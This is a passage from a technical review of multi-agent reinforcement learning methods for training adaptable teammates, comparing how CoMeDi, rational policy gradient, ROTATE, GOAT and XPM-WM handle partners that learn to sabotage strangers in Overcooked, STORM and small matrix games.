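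There is little evidence that this kind of trade occurs outside small tables. The best candidate is the Balance Beam partner trained at β = 0.25, which makes poor moves. It scored 0.192 points lower in self-play than the partner trained at β = 0.5, and it reduced the cross-play score by 0.104. At α = 0.3 the cross-play reduction is worth only 0.03, so the poor moves look more like incomplete training than a profitable trade.

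### Requiring every partner to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy restricts which policies may count as partners at all. A policy is rational, in their sense, if it is a best response to at least one policy that the other player could follow. Rationality-preserving policy optimization keeps the original training objective O but adds this requirement:

maximize O(π) subject to π ∈ BR(π′) for some possible partner π′.

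BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. If the partner picks row A with probability m, column C scores m on average and column D scores 0.9m − (1 − m) = 1.9m − 1. C therefore scores 1 − 0.9m more than D, a difference of at least 0.1. D is never a best response, so the best-response requirement excludes it for any values of α and β.

Requiring partners to be rational also makes a hostile training partner more useful. In another game, columns C and D each score 1 with a different row and 0 with the other, while column E scores −1 with both. An adversary that minimizes the learner's score always picks E, so the learner scores −1 whichever row it chooses. A rational adversary has to pick C or D, so it picks whichever the learner currently handles worse. The learner ends up choosing each row half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

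A convention can meet the rationality requirement even if it scores less than another. In the two-round signalling game, for example, always playing B scores only 0.8, but it is the best response to a partner who always plays B. A large mixed-play weight, by contrast, can eliminate such a convention.

The rationality requirement does exclude habits that are never best. Lauffer and colleagues give a game in which column E scores 1 with either row, C scores 0.9 with row A only, and D scores 0.9 with row B only. Plain cross-play minimization produces (A, C) and (B, D), which they call artificially diverse. With the rationality requirement, both column players pick E, which is better play. But a real stranger might still pick C out of habit, and the agent would then need to know to pick A. Training with only rational partners gives it no practice with such a person.

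### Training through a manipulator

Checking the requirement directly would mean searching all possible partners for one to whom the policy is a best response. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, instead gives each partner its own training companion, called a manipulator. The partner, or "base agent", learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator learns to play in ways that steer the base agent toward high self-play and low cross-play scores. It can affect those scores only through what the base agent learns, because it doesn't play in the games that determine them.

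One round of training works like this:

1. Make temporary copies of the base agents.
2. Train each copy for one or more steps on games with its manipulator.
3. Let the updated copies play with themselves and with each other, and calculate the training objective from the scores.
4. Adjust each manipulator in the direction that would have led to a better result in step 3.
5. Train the real base agents for one step on games with the manipulators.

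The manipulators are no longer needed after training. Only the base agents form the population.

Step 4 requires a gradient that looks ahead through somebody else's learning. Let θ be the base agent's parameters, φ the manipulator's, and U their expected score together. With a learning rate η, one look-ahead step gives

θ′ = θ + η · ∂U(θ, φ)/∂θ.

The objective O depends on the base agents' parameters after this step, and φ affects it only through θ′. The chain rule therefore gives

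dO/dφ = η · (∂²U/∂φ∂θ) · ∂O/∂θ′.

The second derivative in the middle measures how a change in the manipulator's play would change what the base agent learns. Earlier researchers developed this technique, known as opponent shaping, to let an agent influence how others learn.

In the three-column game, a manipulator in the row seat can pick A to teach the column player to choose C, or pick B to teach it to choose E. The manipulator would gain most by teaching D, but C always gives the column player a higher score than D. D can still persist for a while. If the column player starts by choosing each column equally often and the manipulator always picks A, the average score is about 0.63. C and D both beat that average, so both become more likely at first. D fades only later, because it scores just 0.1 less than C.

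Base agents practise with manipulators but have to play with each other. A manipulator could therefore keep its base agent in unusual situations, so that it plays badly with everyone else from lack of practice. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues add partner-play regularization, in which base agents also play some games with each other and receive the ordinary positive reward, at a small weight ε. They used 0.15 in STORM, 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, and zero in the matrix games. They found that values of 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for finding different conventions and values of 0.1 to 0.2 for making agents adaptable. If ε is too large, the manipulators lose their influence.

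### Results in STORM and Cramped Room

When two agents meet in STORM, the coin game, each draws a random coin from those it has picked up, and they score 1 if the colours match. Lauffer and colleagues trained two base agents with a cross-play penalty weight of 0.25. After about 10,000 training episodes, the manipulators had led one base agent to collect green coins and the other red, and the cross-play score fell. The score never reached zero, because the agents first collected different colours but then picked up a matching coin for a partial reward. For example, an agent that holds one coin of each colour matches a partner with only red coins half the time.

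CoMeDi's agents made no such adjustment. Their cross-play score went to zero, or well below zero when they could use the penalty square. The agents trained by rational policy gradient avoided that square.

The sabotage by CoMeDi's agents in STORM probably depended on recognising their partner in situations that mixed play had failed to cover. Lauffer and colleagues suggest instead that STORM may contain the same structure as their matrix game. But an agent that stood on the penalty square whoever its partner was would lose as many points in self-play as in cross-play, which wouldn't improve its training objective at any α below 1. CoMeDi's agents must therefore have reacted to something they saw. Broader coverage does seem to help, since Loo and colleagues found less sabotage than with CoMeDi when they simulated new play from every real self-play and cross-play state. A larger β might also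 have reduced the sabotage, but Lauffer and colleagues don't give the α and β they used for CoMeDi.

In a version of STORM where agents could not see their partner's position, plain cross-play minimization ended training with a score of 0.00, which the paper attributes to self-sabotage. Two pairs that each collected their own colour would do much better on the training objective than pairs that never score, so the result suggests that training failed and is not a clear example of sabotage that improves the objective.

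In Cramped Room, the three methods gave these average scores:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| **CoMeDi** | 220 | 2 |
| **Plain cross-play minimization** | 240 | 1.25 |
| **Rational policy gradient** | 240 | 240 |

Each dish is worth 20 points in this version of the game, according to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, so a self-play score of 240 means 12 dishes and a cross-play score of 1.25 means one dish in 16 games. The agents that blocked the plate dispenser delivered 11 or 12 dishes when paired with copies of themselves, so the blocking must have depended on what their partner did.

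The cross-play score of 240 is strong evidence that the new agents were not sabotaging one another. It doesn't show that they had learned different conventions, because two copies of one ordinary agent could produce the same row of the table. STORM is the better test of the method because the agents there became partly incompatible without using the penalty square.

### A saboteur that passes the test

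In the two-round signalling game, the saboteur shows b, then plays A if the signals match and quits if they differ. It scores 1 with a copy of itself, the highest score the game allows, so it is a best response to itself and meets the rationality requirement as written.

A handshake can meet the requirement even if it takes time, as the one with the misplaced plate does. The best response to that cook includes picking up the plate, although this takes a few steps, and a copy of the cook does this. The requirement excludes D because D scores less than the best response with every partner. If D scored exactly 1 with row A, it would be a best response to A and would also meet the requirement.

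Wang and colleagues make this objection in general terms, pointing out that Lauffer and colleagues' definition requires a best response only from the start of the game. Their own standard also covers later states, requiring that some partner be able to score above a threshold with the teammate from every state the agent in training encounters. The signalling saboteur fails this standard. Wang and colleagues' method, ROTATE, takes half of the starting states for measuring a teammate from self-play and half from cross-play.

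Column D still passes if the threshold is no higher than 0.9. If the agent in training always picks row B, ROTATE rewards a column player for the gap between its score with a best response and its score with this agent, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for C and 0.9 − (−1) = 1.9 for D. ROTATE also adds the best-response score multiplied by a weight. This added term favours C by only 0.1 per unit of weight, so D stays ahead until the weight exceeds 9. The two standards therefore exclude different kinds of sabotage, and a population could need both.

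Rational policy gradient may still avoid the signalling saboteur in practice, for reasons that the formal requirement leaves out. Base agents are never rewarded for a low score. After mismatched signals, quitting always gives −1, and playing A or B never gives less, so no manipulator can make quitting the better choice. A manipulator can only stop the base agent from learning that quitting is bad, either by avoiding mismatched signals or by quitting whenever they occur, which makes the score −1 whatever the base agent does.

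Exploration weakens both tactics. If the manipulator plays A after mismatched signals 1% of the time, for example, the base agent averages −0.98 by playing A and −1 by quitting. The difference is small, but it always favours playing A. In STORM and Overcooked, Lauffer and colleagues gave their agents a small reward for randomness (coefficient 0.01), which helps sustain such exploration. They set the coefficient to zero in the matrix games.

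Partner-play is a more direct safeguard. When the base agent plays with another member of the population and the signals differ, it gives up points by quitting. Any positive ε therefore gives it a reason to stop quitting, provided training lasts long enough and includes such games.

Overcooked leaves manipulators more room. A manipulator could respond to a failed handshake by cooking alone if the base agent stands still and refusing to cook if it doesn't. Standing still would then be the rewarded choice, and the base agent might do the same with a stranger who needed its help. Let the situation arise in a fraction u of games with the manipulator and a fraction x of games with other partners. If standing still gains G points with the manipulator and loses L points with the others, it pays when

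(1 − ε)uG > εxL.

At ε = 0.1 and with G equal to L, the manipulator has to create the situation only slightly more than one ninth as often as it arises with other partners. Partner-play at this weight would therefore not rule out such training, but the difficulty of discovering so elaborate a scheme from noisy gradients may. Lauffer and colleagues report no behaviour of this kind.

It is also unclear how much of the Cramped Room result comes from the rationality requirement. Partner-play directly rewards base agents for scoring well together, while the cross-play penalty reaches them only through the manipulators. If the manipulators had little influence, the population would score well in cross-play anyway. A run without partner-play would help separate the two effects, but Lauffer and colleagues list that setting only for the matrix games.

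### Computing costs and approximate rationality

Lauffer and colleagues estimate that adding manipulators makes training about three times slower than plain cross-play minimization. That method is itself about twice as slow as self-play because it trains twice as many agents, so training with manipulators takes roughly six times as long as self-play. The extra time grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents being trained.

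The look-ahead gradients are also noisy, so training needs large batches of games to stay stable. Lauffer and colleagues avoided PPO, a popular learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, because those limits might interfere with the gradients. They used a simpler algorithm and tuned separate learning rates for the manipulators, the base agents and the look-ahead steps. In STORM, the manipulators' learning rate was 80 times that of the base agents. They wrote in an earlier draft that poor settings could make a manipulator's play collapse until it earned very little reward.

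Training can settle more easily when the manipulator looks further ahead. In the game where the learner should choose each row half the time, training settled on that mixture when the manipulator looked several steps ahead. In rock-paper-scissors, play kept cycling through the three moves unless the manipulator looked more than about eight steps ahead.

There is no proof that the base agents end up rational. They move toward a best response to their manipulators, but the manipulators keep changing, and training may stop before the base agents reach that best response. The draft calls the algorithm "only an approximate solution" to the constrained problem.

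One experiment suggests that the search for a damaging adversary can fall far short. In the version of STORM with hidden partner positions, Lauffer and colleagues trained rational adversaries against a fixed self-play agent that normally scored 0.98. An adversary trained only to lower this score reduced it only to 0.96. Another was trained to maximize the gap between the fixed agent's score and that of a helper that learned to play with the adversary, and it reduced the fixed agent's score to 0.16. If the second adversary really was rational, the first search could have found it too, but ended with a score 0.8 points higher.

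Independent evidence of how well rational policy gradient works is scarce. *JaxAHT* includes CoMeDi and ROTATE but not rational policy gradient, so its benchmark can't provide that evidence.

### Searching among ready-made partners

Stopping the adversary from inventing new behaviour also limits sabotage and takes less compute. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) do this with GOAT, a method described in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. They first train a generative model on 100,000 recorded games between simulated Overcooked partners. The model learns to represent a way of playing as 16 numbers and to produce a partner's actions from them. They then freeze the model and train an adversary to choose the numbers.

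The adversary searches for a partner π that maximizes J(π, π) − J(π, π_C), where π_C is the agent in training. This is the cross-play minimization objective at α = 1, with π_C in place of the existing partners. But the adversary can't change how the model turns numbers into actions, so it can't create a partner with a new handshake.

Chaudhary and colleagues say that the model is by design incapable of simulating sabotage or handshakes, but this depends on what is in the recorded games. When the adversary's only objective was to minimize the agent's score, it found partners that did not cooperate at all, including one that stood still in a corner. GOAT instead looks for partners that score much higher with a copy of themselves than with the agent. It avoids the partner that stands still because that partner scores nothing with either, so the difference is zero. A partner that cooked with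 its copy and stood still with strangers would make the difference as large as possible, and the adversary would choose it unless the model could not generate it.

For a small matrix game, Chaudhary and colleagues trained GOAT's model on eight policies from CoMeDi. If one of those policies had used a dominated action, the model could have learned to reproduce it. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that GOAT depends heavily on enough data, since a model trained on too few examples may memorise them. GOAT avoids new forms of sabotage but gives up conventions that the model can't produce from the games it has seen.

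## Do repaired populations train better teammates?

A population without saboteurs is an improvement only if the generalist agent trained with it plays better with partners it hasn't trained with. Researchers have tested this with people, programs that imitate people, and other trained agents, with conflicting results.

### Coordination Ring with 25 people

Sarkar and colleagues recruited 25 people online to play 40-second games of Overcooked with four agents. One agent had learned by ordinary self-play. Each of the others had learned from a population of eight partners. The table shows the average number of dishes in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where cooks easily bump into each other:

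| Source of the agent's training | With people | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| **CoMeDi** | 3.68 | 5.36 |
| **Plain cross-play minimization** | 2.48 | 3.06 |
| **Statistical diversity** | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | 2.08 | 3.47 |

The CoMeDi agent clearly outscored each of the other three (p < 0.001). There is weaker evidence that it beat the average of 3.25 dishes achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

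The first two populations differed only in the weight on mixed play, so the comparison isolates that remedy well. But the CoMeDi agent also delivered far more dishes when paired with a copy of itself, 5.36 against 3.06 for the agent from the unrepaired population, and this greater skill alone might explain why it did better with people. A fairer test would compare the two agents after stopping the CoMeDi agent's training early, when it delivers about 3 dishes with a copy of itself.

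Skill can't explain the whole table, though. The self-play agent did better than the agent from the unrepaired population when each was paired with its own copy (3.47 against 3.06), but worse when they were paired with people (2.08 against 2.48). So even a population that probably contained saboteurs seems to have been of some use.

The generalist agents in this study also never practised with the populations. Sarkar and colleagues trained each one, π̂, to minimize

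−J(π̂, π̂) − (λ/|D|) · Σ E[ log π̂(a|o) ],

where the sum runs over the partners in the population D, and the observations o and actions a come from games between each partner and its own copy. The first term rewards self-play and the second rewards imitation. An agent trained this way can copy a saboteur's handshake, but it never sees the refusal that follows a failed one. The study therefore leaves out the main reason to expect harm from sabotage, which is that an agent learns little from a partner who makes every action score badly.

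### Generalist agents that practise with the population

Loo and colleagues trained their generalist agents with the generated partners. They compared LIPO, which has no protection against sabotage, with CoMeDi and their own method, XPM-WM, which replaces mixed play with simulated self-play that starts from states reached by matched and mismatched pairs. The simulator is a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in the game. In the rendezvous task, a version of XPM-WM with an exact simulator reduced exits from the arena to about 1% of cross-play episodes, compared with 9% for CoMeDi.

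Loo and colleagues then trained a second, held-out population with each method and paired the generalist agents with it. The scores are dishes per game, averaged over five kitchens:

| Held-out partners | Agent trained with LIPO | Agent trained with CoMeDi | Agent trained with XPM-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LIPO** | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
| **CoMeDi** | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| **XPM-WM** | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |
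| **Published average** | 5.66 | 5.11 | 5.80 |

(The three scores in the last column actually average 5.89.)

The LIPO agent scored higher than the CoMeDi agent with all three kinds of partner, including CoMeDi's own. The XPM-WM agent has the highest average only because it did so well with partners from its own method. If we exclude partners from each agent's own method, the LIPO agent averages 5.65, the XPM-WM agent 5.53 and the CoMeDi agent about 4.5.

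XPM-WM has a clearer lead in a kitchen where each cook sees only the squares next to it and has to find out which recipe to make. The LIPO agent's average reward there was 13.55, the CoMeDi agent's was 13.27 and the XPM-WM agent's was 15.05. The XPM-WM agent also did best with each kind of held-out partner. However, these results come from a single kitchen, and the gap between LIPO and CoMeDi is no larger than one standard error.

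Less sabotage, more skilled partners, or both could explain XPM-WM's results. Its partners averaged 12.36 dishes in self-play, while LIPO's and CoMeDi's averaged about 9. The world model doesn't seem to help by itself. When Loo and colleagues added a world model to two methods that have no cross-play penalty, the generalist agent's score rose from 5.97 to 6.18 with one method and fell from 6.25 to 3.38 with the other.

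CoMeDi may have done poorly because of its settings. Loo and colleagues gave mixed play a weight of 1 but set the cross-play penalty to 0.25 in three kitchens and 0.1 in the other two, whereas Sarkar and colleagues used 0.5. A weak penalty and strong mixed play make new partners more likely to resemble old ones.

Loo and colleagues also tested the three agents with 40 people from their local university. Each person played 20 games, with the kitchen and the agent chosen at random. All three agents scored similarly, so this study did not reproduce CoMeDi's large advantage over an unrepaired population.

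### Kitchens where a refusing partner is good practice

The five-kitchen average hides large differences. These are the generalist agents' published averages over the three kinds of held-out partner:

| Kitchen | LIPO agent | CoMeDi agent | XPM-WM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 7.01 | 7.03 | 7.04 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 11.74 | 8.21 | 9.56 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 4.48 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
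| **Forced Coordination** | 2.21 | 5.01 | 3.70 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 2.75 | 2.33 | 4.66 |

LIPO's largest lead over CoMeDi is in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything it needs to work alone. An agent whose partners often stop working there can learn to do the whole job itself, which helps with any unfamiliar partner. In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, so an agent can't make up for a partner that doesn't cooperate. The CoMeDi agent delivered more than twice as many dishes as the LIPO agent in this layout.

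The overall ranking depends on these two kitchens. Without Asymmetric Advantages, the CoMeDi agent averages 4.35 dishes and the LIPO agent 4.11. Without Forced Coordination, LIPO's overall lead more than doubles.

Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that practicing with saboteurs can help an agent in some kitchens. One of the seven methods they compared trains partners only to make the agent's score as low as possible. It produced the best agent in Asymmetric Advantages and the worst in Forced Coordination.

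Coordination Ring is harder to explain this way. The LIPO agent beat the CoMeDi agent there by 4.48 to 3.02, but in a separate experiment in the same kitchen, people did much better with CoMeDi's agent than with one from an unrepaired population. The experiments differ in their penalty weights, type of generalist agent and test partners. LIPO also trains all its partners at once, while Sarkar and colleagues trained both their populations one partner at a time. Any of these could explain why the results differ.

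### ROTATE and its ablations

Wang and colleagues compared their method, ROTATE, with CoMeDi and with best-response diversity, which has no protection against sabotage. All methods had the same amount of practice in the game. The test partners were 9 to 13 agents per task, drawn from self-play, hand-written programs and best-response diversity. Besides Overcooked, where a dish is worth 20 points, the tasks included Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect apples on a grid:

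| Task | Best-response diversity | CoMeDi | ROTATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level-Based Foraging (% collected)** | 77.2 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| **Cramped Room** | 100.3 | 145.2 | 175.1 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 175.0 | 168.3 | 251.7 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 66.8 | 111.6 | 115.5 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 87.2 | 103.5 | 107.0 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 44.8 | 71.7 | 83.2 |

CoMeDi beat the unrepaired method in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, even though that method generated some of the test partners. ROTATE beat both in all six tasks, but only narrowly beat CoMeDi in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Its advantage was larger with difficult partners. With its worst test partner in Coordination Ring, the ROTATE agent reached 42% of the estimated best possible score, while the CoMeDi agent reached 28%.

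Besides its protection against sabotage, ROTATE differs from CoMeDi in that it keeps generating new partners that exploit the current agent's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore also changed only the partners' training objective within ROTATE. In one variant, the objective was the gap between a partner's score with its best response and its score with the agent. The variant measured this gap only from the start of the game and did not reward competence. It did worse than ROTATE in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. This result is some of the best evidence that removing the incentive to sabotage helps the generalist agent, although it comes from only three training runs per task.

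Wang and colleagues then added a reward for competence from the start of the game. This raised scores in most tasks and narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four of the six, so a partial repair can be useful. However, the reward does not remove the incentive to sabotage. In their five-step game with a destructive action, partners trained this way still chose that action with an average probability of 21% at the highest weight tested. Replacing ROTATE's starting states with CoMeDi's mixed play lowered scores in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

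However, more cooperative partners were not always better. Raising the extra weight that ROTATE gives the best-response score increased the generalist agent's scores with its training partners. But with unfamiliar partners, the agent scored best at intermediate weights in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, and at higher weights in the other three tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with programs trained to imitate recorded human players. They scaled the scores so that 1 is what an imitator gets when paired with a copy of itself. ROTATE and CoMeDi scored within 0.04 of each other in four of the five kitchens, but in Asymmetric Advantages ROTATE scored 0.70 and CoMeDi 0.43. Best-response diversity scored lower than CoMeDi in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages. An imitator is only a rough substitute for a person, who might adapt to the agent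 during the game.

The evidence is less direct for rational policy gradient, which requires every partner to be a best response to some policy. Lauffer and colleagues tested the partners as teammates and did not train a separate generalist agent with them. In Forced Coordination, these partners played almost perfectly with every agent in the comparison when their job was to collect the onions that the other cook passed. This is good evidence that the method produces adaptable agents, but it doesn't show how useful they are as practice partners.

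### Are the partners in Cramped Room really incompatible?

Loo and colleagues' three generalist agents did about equally well in Cramped Room, but researchers disagree about what the populations themselves have learned there. Loo and colleagues measured these average scores, in dishes, for populations of eight:

| Kitchen | LIPO self-play | LIPO cross-play | CoMeDi self-play | CoMeDi cross-play | XPM-WM self-play | XPM-WM cross-play |
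|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 8.99 | 2.40 | 8.29 | 1.58 | 10.23 | 0.43 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 9.07 | 1.76 | 11.23 | 6.80 | 18.28 | 0.83 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 7.77 | 0.11 | 9.45 | 2.74 | 10.81 | 0.03 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 10.50 | 1.99 | 8.84 | 1.61 | 14.23 | 0.07 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 8.47 | 0.36 | 8.94 | 1.26 | 8.25 | 0.72 |

They treat XPM-WM's wide gaps as a success because its partners are skilled and incompatible with one another. Lauffer and colleagues argue that Cramped Room has "very little genuine diversity" and that agents score low in cross-play there only if their training rewards sabotage, so a drop from 10.23 dishes to 0.43 would be a warning sign.

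Their claim is too strong. Their own counterclockwise cook wasn't refusing to work, yet pairing it with a clockwise one almost stopped deliveries in this kitchen. But two traffic directions can't account for XPM-WM's score. Suppose partners with the same convention deliver 10.23 dishes together and all other pairs deliver none. Eight partners form 28 pairs. With only two conventions, at least 12 pairs must match, so the average cross-play score would be at least 4.4 dishes. Bringing it down to 0.43 would take at least seven conventions. That is hard to believe in a kitchen where Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents played almost as well with each other as with their own copies.

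However, the LIPO agent delivered an average of 6.35 dishes in Cramped Room with XPM-WM's held-out partners, although it had never practised with partners from that method, so they did not ruin every game. The score would have stayed near zero if these partners had blocked the plate dispenser whenever they met a stranger, but not if they had merely stood aside, because the LIPO agent could then have cooked alone. Standing aside would also be consistent with the scores of XPM-WM's partners when paired together, which are close to zero, as expected if both stand aside for strangers.

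Researchers could settle the question by measuring how much of the work each player does. They could pair an XPM-WM partner with a skilled stranger, count how often each cook fetches onions, fills the pot and delivers soup, and then replace the partner with a cook that never moves. If the partner keeps working and the pair clearly outscores the stranger with the motionless cook, the partner is not refusing to cooperate. If the partner works with its own copy but adds nothing with strangers, it is either sabotaging or brittle. Loo and colleagues' world model already learns from a record of these events for each player, so the counts should be easy to obtain.

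Mismatched pairs need the same check, since they produce the low scores. If both cooks keep working but get in each other's way, their conventions probably clash. Blocking alone would not prove sabotage. People in Sarkar and colleagues' study complained that the self-play and statistical-diversity agents blocked them or "just stood around the onions and did nothing", even though neither kind of training rewards low scores.

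The Asymmetric Advantages layout may be an even better place to look for sabotage. XPM-WM's partners delivered 18.28 dishes there when paired with their own copies, but 0.83 when paired with each other. Each cook could have worked alone, so two competent cooks who ignored each other should deliver more than one dish.

### Useful partners that the remedies may remove

Real partners can be clumsy, refuse to change their habits, or wait for a signal before they help. A remedy that filters out bad play may also filter out partners like these, and the generalist agent then gets no practice with them.

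A one-move game from Wang and colleagues' appendix shows how this can happen. The agent chooses A or B, and its partner chooses X or Y. If the partner chooses X, the team scores 5 whatever the agent does. If the partner chooses Y, the team scores 1 if the agent chose A and 0 if it chose B. They use the game to show that an objective based only on the gap between two scores favours the partner that plays Y, which does badly with everyone. But only that partner gives the agent a reason to prefer A.

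Suppose the agent always chooses B. The gap between the best possible score and the agent's score is 0 with X and 1 with Y. If the objective adds the best possible score multiplied by a competence weight λ, its value is 5λ for X and 1 + λ for Y. X therefore has the higher value once λ exceeds one quarter, and an agent trained with X has no reason to stop choosing B. If it later meets a stranger who plays Y out of habit, it scores 0 when it could have scored 1. The rationality requirement excludes Y because X is better for the partner whatever the agent does.

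Wang and colleagues chose test partners that were competent with a suitable teammate, so their main tests can't reveal much of this loss. Their comparison included Fictitious Co-Play, a method that adds less skilled partners by saving earlier versions of agents during training. Its agent scored lower than CoMeDi's in four of the six tasks, but the tests gave it little chance to benefit from practice with less skilled partners.

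Loo and colleagues' study with people better shows how agents cope with less active partners. They grouped participants by how often they plated soup, how often they picked up onions and how much they moved, then compared each agent's score with each group to its average across all participants. With people who rarely plated soup, the CoMeDi agent scored 1.87 dishes below its average, the LIPO agent 1.17 below and the XPM-WM agent 0.43 below. With people who rarely picked up onions, the XPM-WM agent fell furthest below its average, by 1.33 dishes, while the other two scored about 0.4 below theirs. The XPM-WM agent did not vary least across the two onion groups, although Loo and colleagues conclude that it varied least across all six groups.

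These groups probably reflect skill as well as convention, since for all three agents the more active group scored above average and the less active group below it. For plating, low scores may also explain low activity, because a pair that makes little soup has little to plate.

Stubborn partners are a particular concern with mixed play, because it trains partners to carry on smoothly from awkward situations and so may make them more forgiving than people are. In Loo and colleagues' tests, both the LIPO agent and the CoMeDi agent scored highest with CoMeDi's held-out partners. An agent that has practised only with such easy partners may not learn to adapt to a stubborn one.

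People do not seem to follow one convention rigidly, at least in Coordination Ring. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match situations from people's games with the CoMeDi agent to the eight conventions in the agent's population. For 20 of the 25 participants, the most common match was the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, but nobody followed a single convention throughout. Three of the eight conventions were almost never the best match. More than half of the situations did not clearly match any convention, so the population left out much of how people played.

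Partners who depend on a signal are the hardest to distinguish from saboteurs. Wang and colleagues' robot chef with its safety stop is a realistic example. ROTATE discourages such a partner, but an agent that practised with one could learn to keep its distance, which would be valuable in a kitchen with real robots. A partner that stops unless somebody picks up a misplaced plate has the same effect on the score, but practising with it teaches nothing useful. The two partners differ in how likely an agent is to meet them, and none of these training objectives accounts for that. Researchers who expect their agent to meet a robot with a safety stop would have to add one to the population by hand.
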